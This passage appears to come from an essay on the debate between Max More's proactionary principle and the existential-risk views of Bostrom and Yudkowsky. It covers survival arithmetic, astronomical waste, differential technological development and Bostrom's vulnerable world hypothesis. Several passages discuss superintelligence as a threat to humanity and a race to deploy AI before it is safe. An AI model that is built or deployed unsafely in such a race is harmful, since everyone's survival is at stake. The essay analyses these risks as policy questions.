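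Bostrom also roughly accepted the Rio version of the precautionary principle and rejected the Wingspread version. In 1945 some of the people building the atomic bomb worried that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk, because people have to act on what they know at the time. In a footnote he called this "the core wisdom of the so-called Precautionary Principle". He added that stronger versions, such as those that assign the burden of proof, can easily become "unreasonably simplistic".

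### Why trial and error fails

Societies learned to deal with car accidents, epidemics and even world wars because these happened repeatedly, and each time enough people survived to change how they did things. An existential disaster can happen only once. Bostrom concluded that people have to foresee new kinds of threat, act before anything has gone wrong, and accept the moral and economic costs of doing so. They cannot rely on limiting the damage and learning from it afterwards, because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors."

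Bostrom called this a "proactive approach". More used the same adjective for his own principle, but to him it meant both anticipating and learning by acting. Bostrom thought the latter was useless against an existential disaster.

The argument applies to the disaster itself, but not to every step before it. Bostrom suggested, for instance, that engineers could confine self-replicating nanobots (microscopic robots) to sealed environments, or make them depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature. People can survive a contained trial of that kind, but its value depends on how closely the small case resembles the large one. Bostrom noted that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a large one, but that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent.

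He also expected markets to supply too little protection, since a reduction in existential risk benefits everyone, including those who do not pay for it. Liability, More's main substitute for prohibition, has a similar weakness. The prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason not to pollute a river, but no company will ever pay damages for human extinction. Fear for their own lives would deter the company's owners somewhat, but they are only a handful of the people at risk.

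### Finney's reply to More's draft

Hal Finney, a cryptographer, replied to More's almost-final draft on 8 November 2005, about four hours after it reached the list. He agreed with the principle and thought it a much better foundation for progress than anything like precaution, but doubted that the people applying it would forecast well.

His doubt came from a discussion on the list the month before. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, had quoted a review of research on two ways of predicting. Someone taking the inside view studies the details of a case and constructs a scenario, while someone taking the outside view ignores the details and looks at how similar cases turned out. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleague Dan Lovallo thought the outside view was much more likely to be realistic. Finney pointed out that More, in parts of his draft, told decision-makers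 to construct scenarios and act on them, which is the inside view. Finney conceded that nobody on the list had settled whether past technologies are a good guide to entirely new ones.

More largely agreed about the bias. In the October discussion, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (More, 2005) had already recommended the outside view and a "premortem", in which planners check their assumptions for likely causes of failure before a project begins.

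Finney also worried, as More did, that regulators suffer for approving a bad product and gain little from approving a good one, so they would keep overestimating risks even if a government adopted More's principle. As a toy example, Finney imagined regulators who profit from the benefits of the technologies they allow and pay equally for the harms. He expected politicians to oppose any such scheme because it would weaken their control. He wanted research into better forecasting methods, including "Idea Futures", an early name for prediction markets, in which people bet on disputed questions.

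These proposals are sensible for drugs and crops, but they do not work for extinction. Bostrom had used the odds in an Idea Futures market to illustrate subjective probability, and then remarked that "only a fool would bet on human extinction", since the winner could never collect. The market price would therefore tend to understate the risk. Finney's regulators would have a similar problem, because they could collect their share of a technology's benefits but could never pay for human extinction.

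### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky, by then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, joined the discussion of More's draft less than two hours after Finney's message. He agreed with Finney that scenario forecasts are biased, and he accepted More's reasoning about medicines. He wrote that even after a careful cost-benefit analysis, the proactionary principle will occasionally kill a few thousand people in full public view, while the precautionary principle "kills many more people, but silently". For medicines, he thought it right to weigh the risk of fatal side effects against the lives a drug would probably save, an argument he called "too brutal for most people to face".

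He denied that the same reasoning works for extinction. His argument was compressed into a single paragraph, but it can be set out in six steps:

1. Humanity as a whole survives enormous losses. In 2005 about 55 million people died every year, and the species continued.
2. Regulators can therefore treat medicines as a long series of decisions. Some approvals go wrong, others save lives, and the best policy is the one with the fewest deaths overall.
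3. Extinction ends the series, so no later success can make up for it.
4. A species is like a person who does not age. Such a person would still die eventually, in some accident. Humanity has lasted this long only because it has faced no significant, recurring danger of extinction.
5. Once a danger of that kind exists and persists, it will kill the species sooner or later, even if it is small in any one year.
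6. Humanity will therefore probably die out "unless the window of vulnerability is bounded, and small". People who accept one more risk whenever the benefits look large enough are not trying to achieve that.

He concluded that More's principle "is the creed of someone who can never really be hurt", in the sense that a mistakenly approved drug can never really hurt humankind.

The second and third steps differ in whether gains on other gambles can offset a loss. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) traced excessive caution to people's habit of judging each gamble in isolation, when gains on some would offset losses on others. This is a good criticism of a drug regulator who looks at one product at a time, but it does not apply to a gamble that can end all further gambles, because no later gains could offset that loss.

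### The chance of surviving a continuing risk

Yudkowsky gave no figures, but the arithmetic behind his fifth and sixth steps is simple. Let *r*₁ be the probability of extinction in the first year, *r*₂ the probability in the second year if humanity survives the first, and so on. The chance of surviving *n* years is

*S*(*n*) = (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × … × (1 − *r*ₙ)

If the risk of extinction is the same every year, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, where *r* is the yearly risk. At 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving five centuries is below 1%. Cutting the risk to 0.1% a year makes the same decline take about ten times as long, so the chance of surviving a thousand years is again about 37%. As long as the yearly risk stays above some fixed level greater than zero, the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero.

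If the risk starts at 1% a year but halves every decade, the yearly risks add up to 10% in the first decade, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third, and so on towards a total of 20%. For small risks, the chance of surviving them all is approximately *e* to the power of minus the total, here *e*^−0.2, or about 82%. Most of the danger comes early, so the chance of survival falls to 90% after ten years and 86% after twenty, but hardly any further after that, however long one waits.

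| Yearly risk | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 500 years | Indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Starts at 1%, halves every century | 90% | 37% | 14% | 13% |
| Starts at 1%, halves every decade | 90% | 82% | 82% | 82% |

The middle row shows why Yudkowsky needed both adjectives. A risk that halves every century is bounded because the yearly risks add up to a finite total, but that total is so large that humanity would probably not survive. The risk must also fall fast enough for the total to be finite. If it were 1 in 100 in the first year, 1 in 101 in the second, 1 in 102 in the third and so on, the chance of surviving *n* years would be 99/(99 + *n*), which is about 50% after a century and 9% after a millennium, and keeps falling towards zero.

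The astronomer Carl Sagan had described such a window in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), in a passage that Bess (2020) uses as an epigraph to *Plan B for Strong AI*. Sagan imagined planetary civilisations that acquire world-altering powers. Some limit what they may do and get safely through "the time of perils", while others perish.

The same calculation applies to technologies as well as years. Suppose a regulator applying More's proportionality test decides that a 1% chance of extinction falls short of a "significant probability", and a hundred technologies each carry that chance. Each one passes the test, and humanity has a 37% chance of surviving them all. The regulator could avoid this by setting a much lower threshold, which More's wording allows, but none of the components of his principle requires anyone to track the combined risk.

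### Analysing a risk and avoiding it

Yudkowsky had opened his message with a different criticism, based on his own failure. In 2001 he had written an elaborate analysis of the risks and benefits of AI policies in *Creating Friendly AI*, his institute's plan for building a benevolent AI. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, attacked it for neglecting politics and quoted its prediction that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". Yudkowsky's later complaint was more basic. After doing the analysis carefully, he had realised that "Nature would have gone ahead and killed you anyway".

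He distinguished a duty to perform a risk analysis from success in avoiding the risk. Anyone can perform the analysis, because it only requires you to "quantify your ignorance". Avoiding the risk requires knowledge, which may be arbitrarily hard to get, and survival may not be possible at all. He thought people confuse the two because a cost-benefit analysis relieves anxiety and protects whoever performs it from blame. He called this bias "defensibility".

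Suppose engineers do not know whether the rock under a planned dam is sound. They estimate a 5% chance that it is not, publish their method, have a panel audit it, appoint a devil's advocate, and build the dam because its expected benefits far exceed its expected costs. They have followed More's procedure well, but the dam will still collapse if the rock is unsound. They could have found that out only by drilling. After a collapse, other engineers would know to drill first, but after an extinction nobody would be left to apply the lesson.

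Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) describes the realisation at greater length and dates it to late 2002. He had once given reasons to tolerate the risk of a fundamental mistake, but he came to see that "the risk I wanted to tolerate would have killed me". In his earlier state of ignorance, he wrote, he could have saved himself only by refusing to go on until he knew "positively that the ground is safe". This amounts to a strong precautionary rule, since it puts the burden of proof on the developer. It is also open to More's standard objection that nobody can prove a technology safe without trying it. That objection holds only if theory and contained tests cannot supply the missing knowledge.

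Yudkowsky's point that analysis does not guarantee safety is hard to dispute, but it applies to every principle. A precautionary regulator can also analyse a danger thoroughly and ban the wrong thing, and most people who analyse a risk probably do better than those who ignore it. The criticism is especially damaging to More's principle because his burden of proof allows people to go ahead when an honest analysis ends in "we do not know". For a drug this is often reasonable, since doctors can withdraw it once they know more.

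### How large the risk has to be

The figure of 1% a year is only an illustration. If the real risk were one in a million a year, humanity would have a 99.99% chance of surviving the next century and a 99.9% chance of surviving the next millennium, and few people would give up much to improve on that. Yudkowsky's argument therefore needs a premise about how large the risk is. His message described existential risk as becoming "possible", which does not establish that premise. Large asteroids have always been able to wipe out humanity, yet he did not regard them as a significant recurring danger.

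Bostrom wrote that it would be "misguided" to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He presented this as a subjective opinion and gave no time frame. He thought that even a 1% probability would justify serious attention.

One way to resist the objection is to deny that the risk is anywhere near so large. Bryan Caplan introduced More's principle on Econlib in 2007 by mentioning that he had already defended "blanket skepticism about supposedly impending disasters". This scepticism fits well with the principle, because someone who thinks that every predicted extinction is negligibly likely doesn't need to make an exception for extinction. The outside view gives the scepticism some support, since many predicted catastrophes did not happen.

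The record is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Bostrom pointed out that anyone able to examine humanity's history must belong to a species that has survived so far, even if most species like it died out. Every observer would therefore find no extinction in their species' past. Famines and epidemics would have left plenty of witnesses, so the sceptic can still fairly distrust the people who wrongly predicted them. But past survival is poor evidence about the danger of total disasters, and even poorer evidence about the danger of technologies that nobody has built yet.

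More took some of the risks seriously. In November 2000, in *AI safeguards*, he told the list about an Extropy Institute retreat he was planning for the following year, where one topic would be how to make a "runaway scenario" in AI less probable. In his lecture of July 2005, less than four months before the exchange with Yudkowsky, he acknowledged that nanotechnology might cause "huge world-eating problems" and that human brains are bad at thinking about extremely rare events. But he objected to the remedies. Bill Joy had proposed that people give up the most dangerous lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, with a verification regime of unprecedented scale to make sure they did. More (2006) called Joy's account of the enforcement needed "a terrifying claim". He also thought that new threats constantly arise from nature and from other people, and that humanity needs the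 freedom to innovate to survive them.

### Delay can also be dangerous

This last point of More's is compatible with Yudkowsky's arithmetic. The yearly risk in the formula includes every cause of extinction, so a restriction that removes one danger may prolong another. Suppose the risk that starts at 1% and halves every decade falls because people are inventing defences. If slower progress held the risk at 1% for an extra ten years before it began to fall, humanity's long-run chance of survival would drop from 82% to 74%. If haste instead doubled the starting risk to 2%, the chance would drop to 67%. The formula can't show whether speed or caution is safer without estimates of these effects.

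Yudkowsky had made much the same point on the list four years earlier. Eugene Leitl wanted AI researchers to "just hold the horses until we're ready". Yudkowsky (2001) argued in reply, in *Keeping AI at bay*, that nobody can eliminate existential risk and that people who cannot tolerate any of it will make bad choices. They will prefer a plan with a 1% chance of no risk and a 99% chance of a 60% risk to a plan with a certain 20% risk, although the first plan's overall risk is 59.4% (0.99 × 60%), almost three times that of the second. He believed then that slowing down would increase the danger.

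When he wrote in 2005 that the species must survive "at all costs", he probably meant that people should minimise the total risk of extinction over time. He can hardly have meant that they should refuse every risk, unless he had abandoned his earlier argument. Bostrom had proposed a similar rule of thumb, "Maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. He distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing whatever has the best worst case. Since some existential risk always remains, the worst case is always extinction, and maximin implies that everyone should "start partying as if there were no tomorrow".

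*Why safety is not safe*, a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong, put the case against delay more strongly. It argued that more than fifty million people die every year for lack of better technology, and that humanity may have only a limited time to develop it. Only the second claim fits Yudkowsky's framework, because it concerns the survival of the species, while fifty million deaths are the kind of loss that he said humanity survives.

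Bostrom left open whether the species should count for so much more than the people now alive, which is a question of values. He observed that if a good future has to include most of the people living today, then even reaching it smoothly eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would have died first. This was a serious objection to waiting for an Extropian who hoped to live indefinitely. Someone who cares equally about all future generations would accept a long delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction.

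### A refutation or a limit

Yudkowsky's argument limits the scope of the proactionary principle, but the principle still applies to most technologies. He accepted it for medicines, and his reasons cover any technology whose worst failure humanity would survive. That includes nearly every technology in More's essays, such as GM crops, pesticides, chlorinated water and vaccines. But More offered his principle as a rule for technology in general, and he applied it to nanotechnology in a lecture that also mentioned world-eating problems. If Yudkowsky was right, the principle at least needs an exception.

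More had already supplied some of what such an exception would require by giving weight to magnitude and irreversibility. A reader could build on this by lowering the required probability as the stakes rise. *Big bang, low bar* (2023), an essay on AI and existential risk, takes its title from a slogan for that idea: the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. More could accept the slogan and still ask for better evidence before any ban, because people can take a risk seriously without restricting the technology.

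Other parts of the draft are harder to adapt. Max More gave "known and proven threats" priority over hypothetical ones, and human extinction by a new technology stays hypothetical until it happens. He also proposed reviewing each decision later, which would be impossible after extinction.

An exception for extinction risks would raise the same problem More saw in the precautionary principle. If any chance of extinction justifies a restriction, opponents of a technology need only describe a way it might end the world. Bostrom's insistence on subjective probabilities partly guards against this, because it requires them to say how likely that outcome is as well as how bad. Even so, two people could agree that extinction deserves an exception and disagree completely about which technologies it covers.

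They could also disagree about what the exception allows. Bostrom's main strategy was to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but he also worked through a harder case, in which a laboratory has built a general-purpose nanotechnological assembler and dangerous replicators will be easier to make than defences against them. He thought governments would have to limit the use of assemblers until the defences were ready, without banning them or doing more than was necessary. This is close to More's demand for narrow restrictions, but Bostrom also wanted governments to monitor compliance thoroughly and, if persuasion failed, to use force against any country that refused to join. His proposal went further than Joy's, which did not include a preemptive strike and whose verification regime More had already found terrifying.

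## How Yudkowsky and Bostrom made an exception for AI

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both continued to favour most new technology after deciding that a few kinds could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible until he concluded that his own early design would have been lethal. Bostrom had favoured most technology and feared a few kinds since he began working on existential risk, and between 2002 and 2019 he made three separate arguments about how to combine these views.

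### A pro-technology childhood

In September 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of blog posts about his past mistakes. In one of them, *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled his father's remark that if the present system had existed a century ago, the government would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, Jerry Pournelle's reply to writers who expected resources to run out and famine to follow. He grew up seeing history as a long contest between the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards and the people who had opposed smallpox vaccination, steam engines and anaesthetics in childbirth.

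The young Yudkowsky had little patience with anyone who claimed the middle ground. When people told him that technology has risks as well as benefits, he assumed they wanted either easy applause or a way to regulate the technology out of existence. He asked whether humanity would have done better with committees to oversee the use of fire. Max More's proactionary principle would later put the burden of proof on people who proposed restrictions, but Yudkowsky went further and presumed that they were arguing in bad faith.

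Yudkowsky's outlook extended to AI. In *My Best and Worst Mistake*, he recalled that in 1996 he wanted a mind that could build nanotechnology for him and took it for granted that a superintelligence would be supremely moral. In another post of the series, reprinted on Read the Sequences, he described being asked how he knew this and dismissing the question as denial. By 1997 he had a more elaborate argument. If moral truths existed, a superintelligence would probably discover them, and if none existed, nothing of value could be lost by building a superintelligence. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he blamed this error on having "a mysterious view of morality".

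### From nanotechnology to AI

Yudkowsky's first doubts were about nanotechnology. In 1997 or 1998, he heard fellow enthusiasts claim that it would be easy to defend against hostile nanomachines, perhaps with impenetrable walls of diamond-like material. He replied that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon, that attackers had had the advantage since 1945, and that people could not even secure computer networks, where they can observe and control every bit. By the end of the argument, he noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at stake.

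He changed very little as a result. According to *Raised in Technophilia*, he decided to go "full steam ahead on AI" so that it would arrive before nanotechnology, but he had already been planning to do so for other reasons. This explains how he could call the future a minefield in January 1999 and still want the Singularity as soon as possible. His list of exceptions was also short. When Carl Shulman asked about other dangers in the post's comments, Yudkowsky replied that he had noticed engineered plagues only after nanotechnology and had not thought nuclear or robotic weapons likely to cause total extinction.

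By 2001, when Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he had accepted that engineers would have to design benevolence into an AI, but he still did not feel that the project could fail. That changed in late 2002, when he worked out what his 1997 proposals would have done if anyone had carried them out. He wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that he had kept his plans unchanged for six years while the doubts accumulated. He now had to tell people "I'm not ready to write code", which lowered his status in a field where people wanted to see programs.

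Yudkowsky also gave up an argument about competitors. Like other AI researchers, he used to say that if a careful project slowed down to work on safety, a careless one would overtake it. He came to think that this treated the problem as a race in which the best entrant wins. He was "not being graded on a curve," as he put it, so a project could be more careful than all its rivals and still kill everyone.

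### What he kept of his old view of regulation

In 2008 Yudkowsky still thought his childhood view had been largely correct about the key mistake made by opponents of technology. His example was the FDA, which was also More's favorite. Thalidomide deformed about 10,000 children worldwide but only 17 in the United States, where the agency had not approved it. Yudkowsky weighed this success against an estimate that the FDA's longer approval process prevents 5,000 casualties a year but causes between 20,000 and 120,000 by delaying beneficial drugs. If those figures are right, the delay causes 4 to 24 times as many casualties as it prevents, not counting the effect of drugs that companies never develop because approval takes too long.

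A reader called "wumpus" objected that the estimate leaves out the harm prevented by having an approval process at all, since many sellers of useless or dangerous medicines never try to get approval. This is a good objection to abolishing the FDA but a weaker one to speeding it up, and the figures support only speeding it up. Another reader, "Emiya", thought that generalising from medicine to all technology was a huge mistake. By then Yudkowsky partly agreed, since he had exempted AI from the generalisation.

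Yudkowsky still wanted other transhumanist technologies, and he was complaining about the burden of proof for human enhancement around the time he was reversing it for AI. In a message of 9 December 2002, which a commenter quoted under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he offered his ideas for enhancing human intelligence to anyone who could find at least $100 million a year and "resolve all the legal problems with the FDA".

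Yudkowsky applied the reversal to people building AI, and in these posts he did not ask any government to enforce it. His present call for a ban came later. In the comments, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, pointed out the weakness of voluntary restraint. Legg expected that making an AI safe would take longer than building the first powerful one, so anyone who insisted on solving safety first would probably not be first, and their safety work would then make little difference. Yudkowsky answered that safety rules out most designs from the beginning and cannot be added as a module to a finished one. He said the researchers who were hurrying ahead had not understood even the basic problems he had already found.

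That answers the charge of wasted effort but not Legg's forecast. If a careless project is likely to finish first, one careful project cannot protect itself or anyone else by waiting. Someone who accepts both the forecast and Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger therefore has a reason to want a rule that binds every project.

A commenter called Alex U asked whether the same reasoning could delay any powerful technology until it was provably safe, given "some non-zero chance" that even the water wheel leads to humanity's downfall. This is More's complaint against the strong precautionary principle. It works against arguments that rely on remote possibilities, but Yudkowsky thought that a builder who did not know how to make AI safe would almost certainly fail, because safe designs were a tiny fraction of all the possible ones. His exception thus depends on a claim about AI that nobody believes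 about water wheels, and a reader who rejects that claim has no reason to accept the exception.

### Bostrom's conditions for transhumanism

Bostrom (2005) stated the combination of views more calmly. *Transhumanist Values* gave three basic conditions for the transhumanist project: global security, technological progress and wide access to the results. Bostrom thought that, other things being equal, society should move forward "as quickly as possible", because about 150,000 people die every day without access to the technologies he hoped for. But he called security the "most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement", because an extinct species cannot enhance itself. He also denied that transhumanism entails optimism about technology.

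Max More would have agreed with much of this, including Bostrom's view that people should choose their own enhancements and that disgust does not justify coercion. But More told decision-makers to weigh safety against progress case by case, whereas Bostrom put existential safety first and pursued progress within that limit.

### Differential technological development

Bostrom first applied this ranking in the principle of differential technological development, which he proposed in 2002 and restated in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The principle is to slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and to speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks from nature or from other technologies. In the 2019 paper, Bostrom explained that this could work even if people will eventually invent everything they can, because the order of invention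 still matters. For example, if the means of making a new plague arrives ten years before a vaccine platform, people have to survive a decade without that defence.

Bostrom argued that researchers should not work on biological weapons, or on enriching uranium with lasers, which would let a country make bomb material in a smaller plant. He thought slightly cheaper nuclear energy would hardly make up for that risk. He also argued that researchers should think twice before speeding up the development of DNA synthesis machines, and should work harder on detecting disease outbreaks and secret weapons programmes. As in 2002, he rejected any attempt to stop technology in general.

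Bostrom kept much of More's principle. He counted the benefits lost through restraint, treated natural and technological risks alike, and aimed at particular lines of research. Scientists and funders can also follow his rule voluntarily. But he gave up the presumption that every technology may go ahead until someone justifies a restriction. He also dropped More's priority for proven threats over hypothetical ones, because the rule is useful only if people act before the dangerous technology exists.

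The main objection is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies are dangerous. Bostrom admitted that this was difficult. He cited David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that a technology is easy to change while it is new, before people know its effects, but hard to change by the time they do. Experts make serious mistakes even about weapons they are building. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute.

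*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen 2023) gives a more extreme example of an expert underestimating a weapon. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said the atomic bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives." Nielsen, a scientist who takes Bostrom's worry seriously, thinks such dangers are hard to foresee because they depend on knowledge people do not have yet.

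Yudkowsky's own history is a further warning that people may accelerate the wrong technology. In the late 1990s he decided to hurry AI along so that it would arrive before nanotechnology, applying differential development before Bostrom had published the idea. He later judged that he had made the wrong choice. The objection is weak against avoiding work on biological weapons, whose purpose is plain, but stronger for a general-purpose technology such as AI, which might help with both attack and defence.

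Incentives are a second difficulty. Bostrom expected markets to supply too little protection but, as Nielsen notes, did not solve this problem. Nielsen suggests taxing AI companies for the harms they cause, perhaps with a tax on danger similar to a carbon tax. He also observes that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several power-oriented people to found what became the leading AI companies, which would mean that identifying a technology as dangerous can speed up its development.

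### "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom's second argument begins with More's favourite concept, opportunity cost, and applies it to the whole future. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live if humanity spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed about 10¹³ stars, each able to power computers that perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain that needs about 10¹⁷. If computers can run human minds, the number of people alive at one time could be

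10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. Bostrom also made a more cautious estimate for readers who doubt that computers could run minds. If each star supports 10 billion biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would still lose more than 10 trillion potential lives.

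Despite this apparently overwhelming case for speed, Bostrom concluded that for a standard utilitarian, who wants to maximise total well-being, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He pointed out that galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can delay technology by only years or decades, so colonising space late would lose very little compared with the near-total loss from never colonising it.

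He did not print the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the future will last *T* years and is equally valuable in each of them, and humanity has a chance *q* of reaching it. A delay of *D* years raises that chance by *p*. The delay breaks even when the expected value is the same with it as without it:

(*q* + *p*) × (*T* − *D*) = *q* × *T*

*D* = *p* × *T* ÷ (*q* + *p*)

If the future lasts a billion years and delaying raises the chance of success from 80% to 81%, the longest worthwhile delay is 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 ÷ 0.81, or about 12.3 million years. This limit depends heavily on how much of the future one counts.

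| Length of future counted | Worthwhile delay for 1 percentage point less risk | Worthwhile delay for 0.01 points less risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 12.3 million years | 125,000 years |
| 1 million years | 12,300 years | 125 years |
| 10,000 years | 123 years | 15 months |
| 100 years | 15 months | 5 days |

Bostrom kept More's demand that decision-makers count unseen losses, and he counted far more of them. He gave up the assumption that counting them favours going ahead. He also abandoned More's preference for immediate and certain threats, since a tiny change in the probability of a remote disaster outweighs almost anything that happens this century. Freedom to innovate matters in his calculation only as far as it affects the total. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now mostly use the phrase "astronomical waste" for the cost of failing to expand into space,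 whereas Bostrom's subtitle referred to the opportunity cost of delay.

Alex U's water wheel is a more serious problem here than it was for Yudkowsky. If reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points justifies a delay of 125,000 years, then a slight suspicion about almost any technology justifies stopping it for a long time. The best reply is that stopping also carries risks, so a vague suspicion does not show that a delay would lower the total risk. Deciding whether to delay then requires good estimates, which the enormous numbers had seemed to make unnecessary.

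### Whether future people count

The argument also depends on a contested view of value. On a person-affecting view, people have duties to those who exist or will exist anyway, but no duty to bring extra people into existence. Human extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed, but it would not wrong the 10³⁸ possible people who would never exist.

Bostrom also considered what a person-affecting utilitarian should prioritise. If nobody now alive will live to see the colonisation of space, each of the 6 billion people then living would lose about 40 years of life on average in an extinction. He put that loss in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but not the only priority. If some people alive today might survive to enjoy vastly longer lives, they would lose much more, whether through extinction or by dying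 of old age before the necessary technology arrives. He concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian should put more emphasis on the speed of technological development and balance the risk of extinction against the risk of dying before the technology arrives.

Suppose that advanced technology would prevent all of the roughly 55 million deaths a year, and that delaying it would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If 6 billion people are alive and only they count, the reduction saves 60 million lives on average, which justifies a delay of about 13 months. A standard utilitarian, who also counts future people, would wait more than 10 million years for the same reduction.

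Many Extropians had personal reasons to prefer the 13 months, and Bostrom gave those reasons some weight. In *Transhumanist Values* he imagined someone painlessly killing all 6 billion people and replacing them with similar ones, and he objected that "human beings are not disposable." That view is compatible with caring about future generations, but it suggests that replacements do not fully make up for the people who die waiting. In a note to the 2019 paper he allowed that, for someone who cares a great deal about existing people, deaths from natural causes such as ageing might outweigh the dangers of technology. He called this the "bleeding world hypothesis".

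There is still a case for caution without the billion-year future. Even on the person-affecting calculation, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers extinction risk by a full percentage point. The larger view of the future adds a reason to accept very long delays, or short ones for very small reductions in risk.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's third argument, in the 2019 paper, is about inventions that nobody can classify beforehand. He compared human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thought that humanity had avoided a black ball through luck rather than care.

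In his main illustration, Bostrom imagined that an atomic bomb could be made with a piece of metal, some glass and a battery, rather than several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Governments could have tried to ban nuclear physics, but someone would have leaked or rediscovered the secret, and among billions of people, some would have wanted to destroy a city. In the optimistic version, he expected the survivors to live without glass or electricity, under constant police surveillance.

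Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves what he called the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a forbidden act, no authority can reliably solve global cooperation problems, and people have widely varying motives. He counted as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, which is a much lower bar than extinction. He divided civilisation's vulnerabilities into four types.

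| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause it | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker fairly safe |
| 2b | Very many people gain by doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden flaw and causes disaster by accident | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into "strange matter" |

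Bostrom considered the hypothesis an open question, but thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it was false. Nielsen calls the rough opposite the "Friendly World Hypothesis", and admits he implicitly believed it for most of his life. More's presumption in favour of innovation is much safer in a friendly world, where people can survive and correct their mistakes. Since nobody can test either hypothesis by surveying all future inventions, the outcome again depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. More would require evidence that a particular invention is a black ball, and in the worst cases that evidence would come too late.

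### Surveillance and world government

If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, differential development can delay a danger that has no defence but cannot protect people from it. Bostrom saw two general remedies. One is policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt at mass destruction, and the other is a global authority able to settle the most serious conflicts between states.

To show what the first might involve, he described a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to computers. AI would look for suspicious behaviour and alert human "freedom officers", who could question the wearer or send the police. He calculated that at about $140 per person per year, states could monitor the world for less than 1% of global output. A government could not build such a system in the hours or days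 after a dangerous discovery, so it might have to build one in advance and leave it mostly unused. He acknowledged that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a later government could switch on.

Bostrom did not recommend the panopticon. He wrote that his argument gave one reason for such powers, and that he had left out most of the reasons against them. He thought these powers would make it safe to continue developing technology, even in a vulnerable world, so he kept More's goal of open-ended progress and was willing to sacrifice a great deal else for it. He gave up More's objection to central control, and also More's reliance on liability, because the threat of paying damages will not deter someone who wants to destroy a city.

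Hanson (2018) responded in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* before the paper appeared in a journal. He doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warned against relying too heavily on governance. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the urn contains black balls but denies that state surveillance would help. Nielsen finds it "not at all clear any benefit is worth the cost", though he would like to know whether someone could design surveillance that demonstrably protects liberty. These critics have a strong point about the remedy, because a permanent worldwide tyranny is itself an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's 2002 definition, and a system built to prevent one such catastrophe might cause another.

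The neck cameras are only partly relevant to AI. Bostrom's clearest example of an AI danger in the paper, which he put in a note, is a race to build superintelligence. The leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. He classed this as a Type 2a vulnerability, and he doubted that watching private citizens would help with that type. It might even make conflict between states worse. He proposed an authority that could regulate the race itself, and noted that, for the purposes of his argument, a dominant superpower could fill this role as well as a treaty organisation could.

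## Kevin Kelly's and Steve Fuller's versions, 2006 to 2016

Bostrom thought governments might need great powers to prevent a catastrophe. Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, also wanted a strong state, but one that would get people to take more risks. His reworking of More's principle is the most ambitious. The technology writers Kevin Kelly and Jamais Cascio proposed more modest alternatives.

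### Kelly's five rules

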